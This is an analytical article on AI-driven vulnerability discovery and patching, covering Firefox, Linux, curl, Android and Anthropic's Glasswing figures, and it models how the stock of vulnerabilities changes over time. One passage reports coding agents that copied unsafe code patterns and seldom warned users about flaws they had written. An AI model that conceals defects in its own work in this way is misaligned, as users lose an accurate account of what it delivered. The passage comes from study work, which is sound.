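Of the other 152 bugs fixed in April, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found 111 by other routes. Mozilla split those 111 roughly into thirds: more bugs found by Mythos Preview, whose fixes shipped in other releases, bugs found by other models, and bugs found by older methods such as fuzzing. The last group, about 37 bugs, is larger than Mozilla's total for any month of 2025. So the older methods were also finding more, or Mozilla was using them more heavily.

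The increase from 22 bugs to 271 shows that the February search had come nowhere near finding all the bugs in the browser. Two of the bugs Mozilla published from the later search were 15 and 20 years old, so they were already in the code in February. The increase doesn't measure how much better Mythos Preview is, because Anthropic's team worked from outside for two weeks, while Mozilla had a purpose-built system, knew its own code and had more than 100 people contributing code to the effort.

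### The releases since April

If April was a one-time clean-up, the bug counts should have dropped afterwards. This is hard to check because, until the autumn, Mozilla's advisories grouped most bugs found by its own staff into a few bundles without giving the number of bugs in each. Mozilla later disclosed that the three bundles for Firefox 150 held 154, 55 and 107 bugs. A bundle in a later release might hold anywhere from a few bugs to a hundred or so.

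Outsiders can count only the bugs that are listed individually, and up to September nearly all of those came from outside reporters. The last column of the table below divides this count by the number of weeks since the previous major release, because Firefox moved from a release cycle of four or five weeks to one of two weeks.

| Release | Date (2026) | Entries | Bundles among them | Singly listed bugs per week |
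|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 151 | 19 May | 31 | 3 | 7 |
| Firefox 152 | 16 June | 40 | 3 | 9 |
| Firefox 153 | 21 July | 63 | 3 | 12 |
| Firefox 154 | 18 August | 58 | 4 | 13.5 |
| Firefox 155 | 1 September | 29 | 4 | 12.5 |
| Firefox 159 | 27 October | 167 | 0 | 83.5 |
| Firefox 160 | 10 November | 99 | 0 | 49.5 |
| Firefox 161 | 24 November | 110 | 0 | 55 |

The jump between September and October comes largely from a change in how Mozilla lists bugs. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) explains that each internally found bug now gets its own entry. Braun and Kerschbaumer, of the Firefox security team, say Mozilla did this because it expects a change in the rules for CVE numbers, the identifiers used in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. They add that CVE counts alone do not reliably measure security, since companies do not have to request numbers for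 bugs they find themselves.

The summer figures therefore cover only bugs found by outsiders. The weekly rate of these finds almost doubled between Mozilla's May and August advisories, even though the browser had just had the largest clean-up in its history. More people searching with better tools could account for this, as in the invented example. In its June list, Mozilla credits 37 single bugs to 29 different names, nearly all from outside the company.

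Mozilla credited Amy Burnett of OpenAI with three bugs in July, five in August, and six of the first 20 entries for Firefox 158. Mozilla's own staff have nine of those 20. Twelve of Burnett's 14 bugs are in the JavaScript engine, which Anthropic's team had searched first in February and fuzzers had tested for years. By November OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 new Firefox vulnerabilities, and EconoTimes reports that OpenAI sent Mozilla suggested fixes with them. The credits don't show whether OpenAI's model found bugs that the earlier searches had missed or ones that Mozilla's programmers had written since.

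The totals from October onward are comparable with April's because both count individual bugs. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026), a Japanese security news report, lists 167 bugs for Firefox 159. The software news site 窓の杜 lists 99 for Firefox 160 in *Mozilla、「Firefox 160」を正式リリース* (2026) and 110 for Firefox 161, the latest release, in *Mozilla、「Firefox 161」を正式リリース* (2026). The three releases total 376 bugs in six weeks, or about 63 a week, excluding the small updates between major releases.

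Mozilla fixed about 99 bugs a week in April, so the rate has since dropped by roughly a third. But April's fixes must include bugs that the models had found in the weeks before. The average over March and April was 57 a week, slightly below the autumn rate. The autumn rate is nearly 13 times the 2025 rate of five a week. Fixes fell and then rose over the last three releases, which are too few to show a trend. The next release is due on 8 December, according to OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 161* (2026).

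The number of bugs found in Firefox has therefore not clearly fallen since the clean-up. The share of serious bugs has also stayed about the same. Mozilla rated 66 per cent of the 271 bugs Mythos found as high-severity, compared with 65 per cent (108 of 167) of the bugs in Firefox 159.

These are also counts of fixes, which lag behind discoveries. Mozilla's bug tracker numbers its entries in order, and the first 20 bugs listed for Firefox 158 have numbers more than 36,000 apart, so some had waited much longer than others. If engineers can fix only so many bugs a week, the count measures their capacity, and the backlog could be growing or shrinking. Fixing security bugs now takes 27 per cent of Firefox's engineering effort, up from about 10 per cent a year ago, according to a Taiwanese news report, *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). Google fixed a record 429 Chrome bugs in June, according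 to the same report, so Firefox is not unusual.

Better evidence comes from a version that hardly changes. Mozilla maintains a few old releases for users who can't upgrade, and adds little to them besides security fixes. The oldest is Firefox 115, from 2023. The advisory for Firefox 148 and each of the five from May to September include a bundle of bugs that were present in Firefox 115. Mozilla rated most of these bundles high, including September's. New code can't explain these bugs, because they have been there for at least three years. Seven months after the big clean-up, searchers were still finding flaws in code that every earlier search could have covered. Mozilla's advisory list shows further security updates for Firefox 115 on 13 and 27 October and on 10 and 24 November.

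### The Linux kernel and curl

In Firefox, the model, the method and the effort all changed at once. Work on the Linux kernel by Shoshitaishvili's team at Arizona State University makes their effects a little easier to separate. The team's total rose from about 300 vulnerabilities to 600 and then 1,000 as it improved the way it used and trained older GPT models.

The first search therefore found at most 30 per cent of the kernel's bugs, although a reader who knew only about that search might have thought it was thorough because it found 300. Improving the workflow could not have doubled the number found if few bugs had remained. The kernel's total is unclear because nobody has said how many of the 479 bugs credited to Mythos are also on the team's list. The kernel held at least 1,000 bugs if the list included all 479, and at least 1,479 if it included none.

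The team did not repeat one fixed search, so its results measure how many bugs a method leaves behind, not the rate of depletion. The daily duplicate reports to the kernel's developers do suggest that ordinary users of popular tools are running short of the bugs those tools find easily. The same code can be running short of those bugs and still contain others that a different method would find.

EconoTimes later reported that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 kernel vulnerabilities and produced 948 working exploits that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Reproducing a vulnerability normally means triggering a known one, so these results test the model's skill and don't add to the count of new finds. They do suggest that a large share of known kernel bugs can be used in attacks, and therefore that the finds were not mostly trivial.

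By contrast, easy-to-find vulnerabilities in the file-transfer tool curl seem to have run low. Only one of the five vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview's scan had marked "confirmed" was real. The maintainers rejected 19 of 34 later reports, leaving at most 15 real ones.

One scan that finds few bugs can't show that curl's bugs are nearly gone, because curl is small. It has somewhat under 200,000 lines of code, while Firefox has more than 20 million. If Mythos Preview had found bugs in curl at the same rate per line as in Firefox, it would have found about three. It found one, and at that rate the chance of finding one or none is about one in four. Mozilla searched only selected parts of Firefox, so the rate per line searched was higher, which makes the curl result somewhat stronger evidence than this calculation suggests.

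A high share of rejected reports is also ambiguous, because it can mean that few bugs are left or that the reporters were careless. A searcher who raises ten false alarms on every pass will be wrong 10 per cent of the time if the code still has 90 bugs to find, and half the time if it has ten. Only 22 of the 112 reports that Anthropic's team sent to Mozilla in February counted as vulnerabilities, partly because Mozilla had asked to see everything, unchecked, and Firefox turned out to still have many left.

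### What a search uses up

These cases support the idea that a given search method eventually runs out of bugs it can find. Reports of old bugs in OpenBSD became rarer, a fuzzer needs more work to find each further bug, and the best-known AI scanners found little in curl. A new method then finds bugs that the old one could not, as happened twice in Firefox within a year and twice in the kernel without a new generation of models. None of the three modern cases shows a large program running out of undiscovered bugs.

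This is evidence against forecasts like Chauvin's, that Mythos Preview and earlier tools had found 70 to 80 per cent of the severe bugs in the code Mythos Preview reviewed. If April's fixes were three quarters of Firefox's severe bugs, about 90 were left, but Firefox 159 alone fixed 108. This doesn't refute his forecast, because some of those 108 were probably in files that Mozilla had not yet searched or in code written since, and his estimate covers neither.

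Defenders have better prospects of shrinking the attacker's arsenal. An attacker who has only last year's tools will find little in code that defenders have searched with this year's, and defenders can keep it that way by searching again with each new model. But an attacker with a better method can still find vulnerabilities that all earlier searches missed.

Mozilla could test this properly on Firefox 115, whose code has barely changed since 2023. It could run one model over the code several times with the same budget, fix what each run finds, and use Böhme's formula to see how many bugs keep turning up only once. It could then repeat this with the next model. If the second model's first run found about as many bugs as the first model's first run, the fixes would have done very little to deplete the bugs beyond the first model's reach.

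## New code and newly introduced vulnerabilities

Firefox 115 hardly changes any more, so searchers could in principle run out of bugs in it. In most software, programmers keep adding features and rewriting old parts, and some of those changes introduce new vulnerabilities. Even a repair can introduce one. The security company Bitdefender describes a Linux kernel change that fixed a deadlock, a state in which parts of a program wait for each other forever, by removing a single call. The removal caused a memory leak that stayed in the kernel for 19 years.

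New vulnerabilities also come from upgrades to outside libraries and gradual changes in configuration, according to *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026). In its model of an organisation's systems, searching eventually uses up the vulnerabilities only if no new ones arrive. Otherwise, the number remaining depends on how fast new ones arrive and how long each one lasts.

### How long vulnerabilities last

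Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, measured the time between the change that introduces a vulnerability and the change that fixes it. They linked 5,914 published vulnerabilities to their fixes in 11 open-source C and C++ projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Chromium, the basis for Google Chrome. They estimated when each vulnerability was introduced by taking a weighted average of the dates when programmers last changed the lines around the fix before it was made. They tested this method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins others had already traced. Estimates for single vulnerabilities could be wrong by years, but the average was only 117 days too long, so they relied on averages of 20 or more vulnerabilities.

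The average vulnerability lasted 1,501 days, or just over four years. The average ranged from about two years in Chromium to nearly nine in tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. The lifetimes closely followed an exponential curve with a half-life of about 1,040 days, which means that people removed roughly the same share of the remaining vulnerabilities each year, whatever their age.

The average age of the vulnerabilities that developers fixed also rose, by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues found no evidence that programmers were introducing significantly fewer vulnerabilities than before. A drop in new vulnerabilities could have raised the average age by leaving mostly old ones to fix. But it would also have changed the shape of the curve, which kept its shape while it stretched. The researchers did find that vulnerable code had a shorter life than ordinary code,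 so the fixing was doing some good.

They expected modern fuzzers, which open-source developers adopted widely around 2016, to find the old memory bugs in Linux and then keep lifetimes short, but they saw no such effect. Researchers fuzzed the kernel's USB drivers and reported a batch of vulnerabilities in 2017, then another in 2019.

These figures cover only vulnerabilities that somebody found. Bugs that every method of the time missed are not in the data, so the true half-life is longer than 1,040 days.

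Ordinary bugs are found sooner than vulnerabilities. Qu's *Who Writes the Bugs?* reports that 125,000 Linux kernel bugs of all kinds lasted an average of 2.1 years, compared with 4.7 years for the kernel vulnerabilities in the 2022 study. Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?* gives the median as 0.7 years. One likely reason is that many ordinary bugs annoy users, who report them, while a vulnerability may be noticed only by someone attacking it. Race conditions lasted more than twice as long as other types in Qu's data, which fits Chauvin's doubts about them. Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant difference between types of kernel vulnerability, but they used broader categories.

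### Where the stock settles

In the bookkeeping equation, the latent stock S grows by the number of vulnerabilities introduced each year, I, and shrinks by the number fixed. The exponential curve suggests that the number fixed is a steady share of whatever stock there is. If r is the yearly rate of removal, then

change in the stock per year = I − r × S.

A small stock yields few fixes, so it grows. A large one yields many fixes, so it shrinks. It stops changing when r × S equals I, which happens at

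S = I ÷ r.

The removal rate follows from the half-life: r is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by the half-life in years. With a half-life of two years, r is about 0.35, and 100 new bugs a year lead to a stock of about 289. With a half-life of six months, r is about 1.39 and the stock settles near 72. (A rate above 1 is possible because removal goes on all year, as with compound interest. At 1.39, a quarter of the bugs present at the start of a year are still there at the end.)

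Since r is also 1 divided by the average lifetime, the stock equals the yearly inflow times the average lifetime. If programmers add 100 vulnerabilities each year, the stock would be about 207 with Chromium's average lifetime and about 712 with OpenSSL's, which is about seven years.

If defenders find and fix every vulnerability in one effort and then return to searching at the old pace, the stock climbs back towards its old level, closing half the remaining gap in each half-life. The table compares this one-time effort with a lasting improvement in search, for a program that starts with 289 vulnerabilities and gains 100 a year.

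| Years later | One clean-up to zero, then a two-year half-life | No clean-up, but a half-life of six months from now on | Clean-up and a half-life of six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 289 | 0 |
| 1 | 85 | 126 | 54 |
| 2 | 144 | 86 | 68 |
| 4 | 216 | 73 | 72 |
| Long run | 289 | 72 | 72 |

The perfectly cleaned program has fewer vulnerabilities for about 16 months. After that, the uncleaned program that people kept searching has fewer, and the gap widens every year. Continued search therefore keeps the stock low after the benefit of a clean-up has worn off.

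In the long run, developers fix I vulnerabilities a year in every column of the table. Better search reduces the number waiting in the code but doesn't change how many are found each year. Faghani describes the same two phases, with a burst of discoveries while AI drains a large pool, followed by a persistent minimum set by the inflow. Schneier predicts that Microsoft's record monthly totals will eventually fall. That is compatible with this result, but the totals would fall to the rate at which Microsoft's programmers introduce new vulnerabilities, not to zero.

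Evidence from fuzzing indicates that some bugs are harder to find than others, which the formula ignores. Suppose that 80 of the 100 new bugs each year are easy to find, with a half-life of six months, and 20 are hard, with a half-life of ten years. The stock of easy bugs then levels off at about 58 and the stock of hard bugs at about 289, so hard bugs are a fifth of new bugs but more than four fifths of the total stock. Searching faster for easy bugs barely changes that total, though it does disarm attackers who can find only those.

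### Reducing the inflow: Android

Developers can also lower the stock by introducing fewer vulnerabilities. The best evidence comes from Android, Google's phone operating system. Programmers manage memory by hand in C and C++, and mistakes in doing so caused 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019. Around that time the Android team began writing new code in languages that prevent most such mistakes, chiefly Rust, Kotlin and Java, and left most of the old code alone.

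Google (2024) explains why this could work without a rewrite. If vulnerabilities have an average lifetime of L years, code that is *a* years old should contain a fraction e^(−a/L) of the vulnerabilities it had when new. New code would then have 3.4 times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code using the four-year average from the 2022 study, and 7.4 times as many using the 2.5 years that Google measured in Android and Chromium. New code is therefore the most dangerous, and replacing the oldest code first would waste most of the effort.

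Google also simulated a program that doubles in size every six years and takes ten years to move its new code to memory-safe languages. In the simulation, memory vulnerabilities fell steeply even though the amount of unsafe code kept growing. Android's actual count of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google had projected 36 for 2024.

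If programmers had stopped introducing memory bugs into Android in 2019, an average bug lifetime of 2.5 years would have cut the count from 223 to about 30 five years later. Android came close to that while its programmers were still adding C++, so something else must have helped. Google suggests that its parallel work on making the unsafe code safer contributed.

The word "decay" can mislead here. Old vulnerabilities disappear because people find and fix them or replace the code. A team that stopped introducing new vulnerabilities and also stopped searching its old code would keep its old vulnerabilities.

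Android's improvement was limited to memory-safety vulnerabilities. If the counts and percentages cover the same bulletins, Android's total vulnerabilities roughly halved, from about 293 in 2019 to about 150 in 2024, while those unrelated to memory safety rose from about 70 to about 114. Memory-safe languages don't prevent other mistakes, such as forgetting to check whether a user has permission to open a file.

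Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that memory-safety flaws had fallen below 20 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time. Android then contained about five million lines of Rust, in which the team had found one potential memory vulnerability, a buffer overflow that it fixed before release. That is a rate of 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 for Android's C and C++. The comparison favours Rust because its code is newer and people have had less time to find its bugs. But even if nine in ten of the Rust vulnerabilities had been missed, the rate would be 2 per million lines, about 500 times lower than for C and C++.

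Rust changes also took less work. Android's developers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, and reviewers spent about 25 per cent less time on them. A team that moves its new code to Rust therefore has reasons besides security to keep using it. Unlike a clean-up of existing code, writing new code in Rust keeps the number of new vulnerabilities lower for as long as the team does it.

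### The quiet period after a release

*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) found that attackers do worse just after a release than they do later, a pattern it called the honeymoon effect. This is the opposite of what we would expect if new code has the most vulnerabilities. The study examined 700 releases of 38 popular programs from the years around 2000 and recorded when the first few exploitable vulnerabilities in each release became public. The median time from release to the first vulnerability was 110 days. In 62 per cent of releases, that time was longer than the time between the first vulnerability and the second, and the median ratio of the two was 1.54.

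If vulnerabilities were found at a constant random rate, the wait for the first would be longer than the wait for the second in half of all releases, so 62 per cent is moderately high. But if the easiest bugs were found first, the share should have been below half, which is what the researchers expected from studies of ordinary bugs.

Their explanation is that attackers need time to learn a program. Of the first vulnerabilities, 77 per cent were also present in earlier versions, whose code attackers could already have studied. The honeymoon ratio for these older flaws was about half the ratio for new ones. About a fifth of the first vulnerabilities had no honeymoon, because the developer released the new version with a flaw that was already public.

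The high share of old flaws is consistent with Google's finding that vulnerabilities concentrate in new code, because a new version consists mostly of old code. If a tenth of the lines are new and each is 3.4 times as likely as an old line to hold a vulnerability, the new lines hold about 27 per cent of the vulnerabilities. The other 73 per cent are in old code, close to the share Clark and colleagues counted.

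The honeymoon protects users by limiting how many exploits attackers have. It doesn't reduce the number of latent vulnerabilities, which are in the code from the first day. If the honeymoon exists because attackers need time to learn new code, AI models should shorten it considerably, since a search like Carlini's needs no prior knowledge of the program. A developer who runs the same search before release would lose nothing from this change, but one who waits for outside reports would lose most of the 110 days.

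### What AI-written code adds

AI changes the inflow of new vulnerabilities by letting people produce more code and by changing the number of flaws in each piece. Measurements of the second effect vary with what the researchers counted.

Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) tested 11 new models on 80 coding tasks. The models produced secure code 56 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent a year earlier, and the best of them, GPT-5.5, did so 68 per cent of the time. They did well at avoiding injection flaws in database queries, but avoided cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another user's browser, only 15 per cent of the time. Veracode sells security testing, and its tests had no human comparison group, so the results don't show whether people would have done better.

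Weaknesses are less common in real code than in test tasks. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a scan of 7,703 files on the code-sharing site GitHub that were attributable to AI tools. Python had the highest share of files with at least one detectable weakness, at 12.1 per cent. Test tasks usually focus on situations where mistakes are easy to make, which most ordinary files don't contain.

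Fewer sources compare AI-generated code with human code. TechRadar's *AI-generated code contains more bugs and errors than human output* reports figures from CodeRabbit, which sells code review. CodeRabbit found an average of 10.83 issues in each proposed change made with AI and 6.45 in each human one, a ratio of 1.7. These counts include problems of every kind, most of which would not have been vulnerabilities. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) notes that two earlier experiments with programmers who used AI assistants reached partly conflicting conclusions about security.

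The most troubling result links the existing stock of vulnerabilities to the inflow of new ones. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents, AI systems that read a project's files and edit them. The researchers removed code from 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory flaw had once existed, then asked agents to rewrite it from a short description. They used two copies of each project, which differed in whether similar code elsewhere contained the necessary safety check. They then tested the rewritten code with an input known to trigger the original flaw.

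All five models wrote secure code less often when the surrounding code was unsafe, by 35 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code 91 per cent of the time in the safe projects and 42 per cent in the unsafe ones. Telling the agents to follow the project's style widened the gap, and warning them about security narrowed it but didn't close it. The gap was only about 8 points when agents wrote web applications that didn't depend on the neighbouring code.

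When the researchers asked three of the models to review the code they had just written, the models identified the flaw in about 70 per cent of cases. When not asked for a review, GPT-6 Astra never warned the user about the flaw in its final message, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 12 per cent of cases.

The 20 places were chosen to be dangerous, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary programming. The mechanism probably does, and it changes the formula. Suppose that each vulnerability in the stock causes agents to write *c* new copies a year, on top of the usual inflow. The stock then settles at

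S = I ÷ (r − c).

If each vulnerability produces one copy every ten years, *c* is 0.1, and the stock in the example settles at 406 instead of 289. With a half-life of six months, it settles at 78 instead of 72, so copying has little effect when search is fast. If *c* exceeded *r*, the stock would grow without limit. Nobody has measured *c*, but if it is positive, removing a flaw also prevents agents from copying it.

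### Flaws in AI-written patches

If models also write the patches, a bad patch can leave a vulnerability in place or add another. For *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the password manager company 1Password had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 try to patch six recent vulnerabilities, including one in Linux and one in Chrome. It analysed 6,080 patches after excluding 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the real fix.

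| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else of importance | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed unrelated behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Some of the instructions were deliberately wrong. The share of clean fixes rose to 31 per cent with only correct instructions and fell to 15 per cent with wrong ones. More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile, because they blocked one route to the dangerous code but left the code in place.

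The last row of the table combines patches that merely fail with patches that add a vulnerability, and only the second kind raises the inflow. 1Password also picked flaws that had to be repaired in several places, and it reported criticism that its cost limits and default settings may have held the models back. The result is a reason to check AI-written patches before installing them, but it is a poor estimate of what a careful team would achieve. Each attempt cost between two and three dollars, so a team can afford many, but it then has to work out which of them is right.

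### Reviewing code before release

The models that add flaws can also be used to look for them before release, as Mozilla planned to do with each Firefox patch. A simple calculation shows how the two effects compete. Suppose again that a team introduces 100 new vulnerabilities a year. Suppose that AI comes to write half its code, roughly the share Veracode reports among organisations using AI coding tools, and that AI-written code has 1.7 times as many vulnerabilities, which is CodeRabbit's ratio for all issues. Suppose also that the team ships twice as much code as before, and that a review catches 70 per cent of new flaws, the rate at which Sun's agents recognised their own.

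| Situation | New vulnerabilities a year | Stock settles at |
|---|---|---|
| People write all the code | 100 | 289 |
| AI writes half, same amount of code | 135 | 390 |
| AI writes half, twice as much code | 270 | 779 |
| The same, with review before release | 81 | 234 |
| The same, with review and a half-life of six months | 81 | 58 |

Review slightly more than offsets the extra flaws here. If the team shipped three times as much code instead of twice, the inflow after review would be about 122, higher than at the start. A review that catches 70 per cent of flaws can offset a little more than a threefold rise in the number written, whatever the cause. The 70 per cent is uncertain. The agents were looking at a short piece of code with a flaw in it, and Sun and colleagues did not report how often the agents would raise a false alarm over code without one.

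Review should reduce the number of vulnerabilities attackers know about proportionally more than the total number, since an attacker with the same model would tend to miss the flaws that survive review.

Schneier is hopeful about new software for similar reasons. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), an essay for the security magazine CSO, he predicts that developers who build AI bug-finding into their work could ship code without easily findable vulnerabilities. He writes that programs an AI creates on demand for one person are full of flaws at present, but outsiders usually can't get a copy to study, and some of these programs will exist only briefly. He expects more trouble from cameras, industrial equipment and other devices that run old software, which often has no team to update it.

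### Code that people no longer understand

Holley's claim that defenders can find every defect depends on people being able to understand the code. In a footnote to his April post for Mozilla, he warned that as AI does more of the development, programs may become too hard for people to understand, and their bugs may grow more complex at least as fast as models get better at finding them. He called human-comprehensibility "an essential property to maintain", especially in browsers and operating systems.

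Such code would both raise the inflow of vulnerabilities and slow their removal. If the inflow doubled and the half-life rose from two years to four, the stock in the example would settle at about 1,150, four times its original level.

Most of the flaws that researchers have measured in AI-written code so far are familiar ones, such as missing safety checks and unfiltered input, and models can recognise many of them when asked. These flaws come from copying and carelessness, which review can reduce, but developers review a shrinking share of what agents write, according to Sun and colleagues. Sun and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 68 per cent of whom used coding agents daily at work, and a statement by Google that agents generate 75 per cent of its new code. Vulnerabilities in human-written code had a half-life of nearly three years, and most agent-written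 code is younger than that, so nobody yet knows how long its bugs will last.

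## From found bugs to installed fixes

Many open-source maintainers and security analysts think the number of existing vulnerabilities matters less than optimists and pessimists suppose, because models already find bugs faster than people can fix them. Anthropic took this view in its May progress report, writing that the pace of software security used to be limited by finding flaws and is now limited by checking, reporting and patching them. When the company widened access in October, the experts Todd cited also called fixing flaws the real bottleneck.

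If they are right, a better search no longer speeds up the clean-up. Suppose a project's maintainers have time to fix 200 vulnerabilities a year and programmers introduce 100 new ones. By the bookkeeping equation, the latent stock falls by 100 a year whether a model finds 800 flaws or 8,000. Finding more flaws only helps the maintainers choose which 200 to fix.

The number of vulnerabilities still matters. At that pace, the maintainers would take ten years to fix 1,000 and a century to fix 10,000. If there are few, they can fix most of those an attacker might find, even in a short time.

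### Anthropic's open-source findings, stage by stage

Anthropic's dashboard for its scans of open-source software is the most detailed public record of what happens to bugs after a model finds them. These are its totals for 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
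| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| of which after review | 1,862 |
| of which directly, without review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a model produced, before anyone checked it. The outside firms have reviewed about 17 per cent of them. Nobody knows how many of the other 31,590 are real, because the firms started with the most serious-looking ones rather than a random sample.

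The reported bugs in this list are not a subset of the confirmed ones. Nearly two thirds of the reports went straight to maintainers without review, mostly because the maintainers had asked for all findings. Of the 6,009 confirmed findings, only 1,862 had been reported after review. Some of the remaining 4,100 or so are repeats of other findings, and Anthropic may have reported others directly. But the company also says that many bugs it knows to be real are still unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them.

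Maintainers had patched 12 per cent of the vulnerabilities they received, up from 6 per cent in May, when they had fixed 97 of the 1,596 that Anthropic had reported. Fixes rose from 97 to 629 in a little over 23 weeks, or about 23 a week. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the other 4,458 bugs they had been told about, even if nobody reported any more. Meanwhile, the models added more than 11,800 candidates between early September and early November.

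Anthropic gave three reasons in May why so few bugs had been patched. Most reports were still inside the 90 days that maintainers normally get. Some maintainers fix bugs without announcing it, so the company can miss those fixes. And the maintainers receiving its reports were already overloaded. The first reason has since weakened. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 bugs reported by May, about 60 per cent of those bugs would have remained unpatched more than five months later. Some of the reports will have been repeats or false alarms, so the true share of neglected bugs is lower, but the 90-day window can't explain how many remain.

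According to the same report, serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the bugs already patched, which were then 75 of the 530 serious ones reported. The programme was six weeks old, so the average could not yet include any bug that needed three months to patch.

### Why VulnCheck counts 217 fixes

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, puts the number of fixes at 217, and its 9 November article called the result a staggering failure. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Anthropic had not answered a request for comment by publication.

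The 629 is the count on Anthropic's dashboard of reported flaws for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two numbers and concluded that VulnCheck had quoted its figures correctly but interpreted some of them in a way that Anthropic's definitions don't support.

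The gap predates the November update. In early September, Garrity found 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. Delay could explain at most part of this difference. Anthropic generally waits about 45 days after a fix before it publishes the details, and it may change an entry's status only then. But those 421 patches were all more than 45 days old by 2 November, and the ledger still showed only 217.

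VulnCheck's own research supports the higher number. Its list of published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic had reached 442, and developers usually publish a vulnerability together with its fix. The list may include some flaws missing from the ledger, but 442 published flaws are hard to reconcile with only 217 repairs.

The share of findings that have been fixed depends more on the denominator than on whether the number of fixes is 217 or 629. VulnCheck divides its 217 by all 37,966 candidates, which gives 0.6 per cent. Maintainers had never heard of most of those candidates, so they could not have fixed them. Of the bugs they had been told about, the share fixed is 4 per cent with the ledger's figure and 12 per cent with the dashboard's. Either way, few findings have led to fixes. Anthropic's checking holds back most of the candidates, and maintainers' lack of time holds back most of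 the reports.

VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2 per cent of findings are true positives, meaning real vulnerabilities. That figure covers only the 6,376 findings that were reviewed, of which 6,009 were confirmed. It also counts as true positives bugs that someone had already reported and real bugs that maintainers decide not to fix, for example because users can't normally reach the faulty code.

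In an early trial of Anthropic's newer scanning service, testers checked 97 findings rated high or critical. They judged 85 to be new and valid, 11 to be genuine bugs that repeated known issues or other findings, and one to be invalid, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*. The true positive rate was 99 per cent by the dashboard's definition, which counts repeats, but 88 per cent if only new bugs count. Maintainers can be stricter than hired reviewers, as curl's were when they rejected more than half of a batch.

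Outsiders can check little of this. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the bugs had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Around the same time, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, noted that Anthropic had disclosed details of only 27 of 1,611 ledger entries. The think tank asked AI developers that experiment on open-source projects to publish more of their data and to show restraint. Keeping an unfixed bug secret protects users, so developers can safely disclose the entries in such a ledger only as fast as maintainers fix the bugs.

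### What partners fixed in their own products

The dashboard leaves out the larger part of Project Glasswing, in which companies searched their own software. Outsiders can't count the bugs a company finds and fixes without disclosing them. The best-known total, at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, comes from a survey that only some partners answered. Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software added 5,500 between April and October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026), and more than 33,000 of the combined total had so far been rated high or critical.

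Anthropic called the total a likely undercount and expected "the true impact to be at least five times higher", as The Hacker News quoted it. Five times the total would be about 650,000 vulnerabilities. That estimate assumes that partners who did not answer the survey had found about as many on average as those who did, but companies with good results may have been more likely to reply. The survey counted bugs that partners had verified, and Anthropic did not say how many of these they had fixed.

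By May, one partner, Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical in severity. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Another partner, the firewall maker Palo Alto Networks, put out one release with more than five times the usual number of patches.

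Microsoft, a founding partner, publishes its fixes every month on Patch Tuesday. The table combines press counts: April and May from Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday on Pace to Break Annual Vulnerability Record* (2026), June from CyberScoop (2026), July and August from Schneier's September post, September from The Stack's *Microsoft shatters Patch Tuesday record with nearly 1,000 fixes released*, and the last two months from Krebs's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026).

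| Month (2026) | Vulnerabilities fixed |
|---|---|
| April | 173 |
| May | more than 137 |
| June | 206 |
| July | 570 |
| August | about 620 |
| September | 974 |
| October | more than 1,400 |
| November | 1,093 |

A year earlier, Microsoft averaged around 100 flaws a month. Its total for 2026 had passed 5,100 by November, four times its previous full-year record of 1,245 in 2020. The monthly counts are inexact because sources differ in which products and late additions they include. Muncaster (2026), in *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws*, counted 142 more flaws for November than Krebs did and called the month a record, but by Krebs's count it fell short of October.

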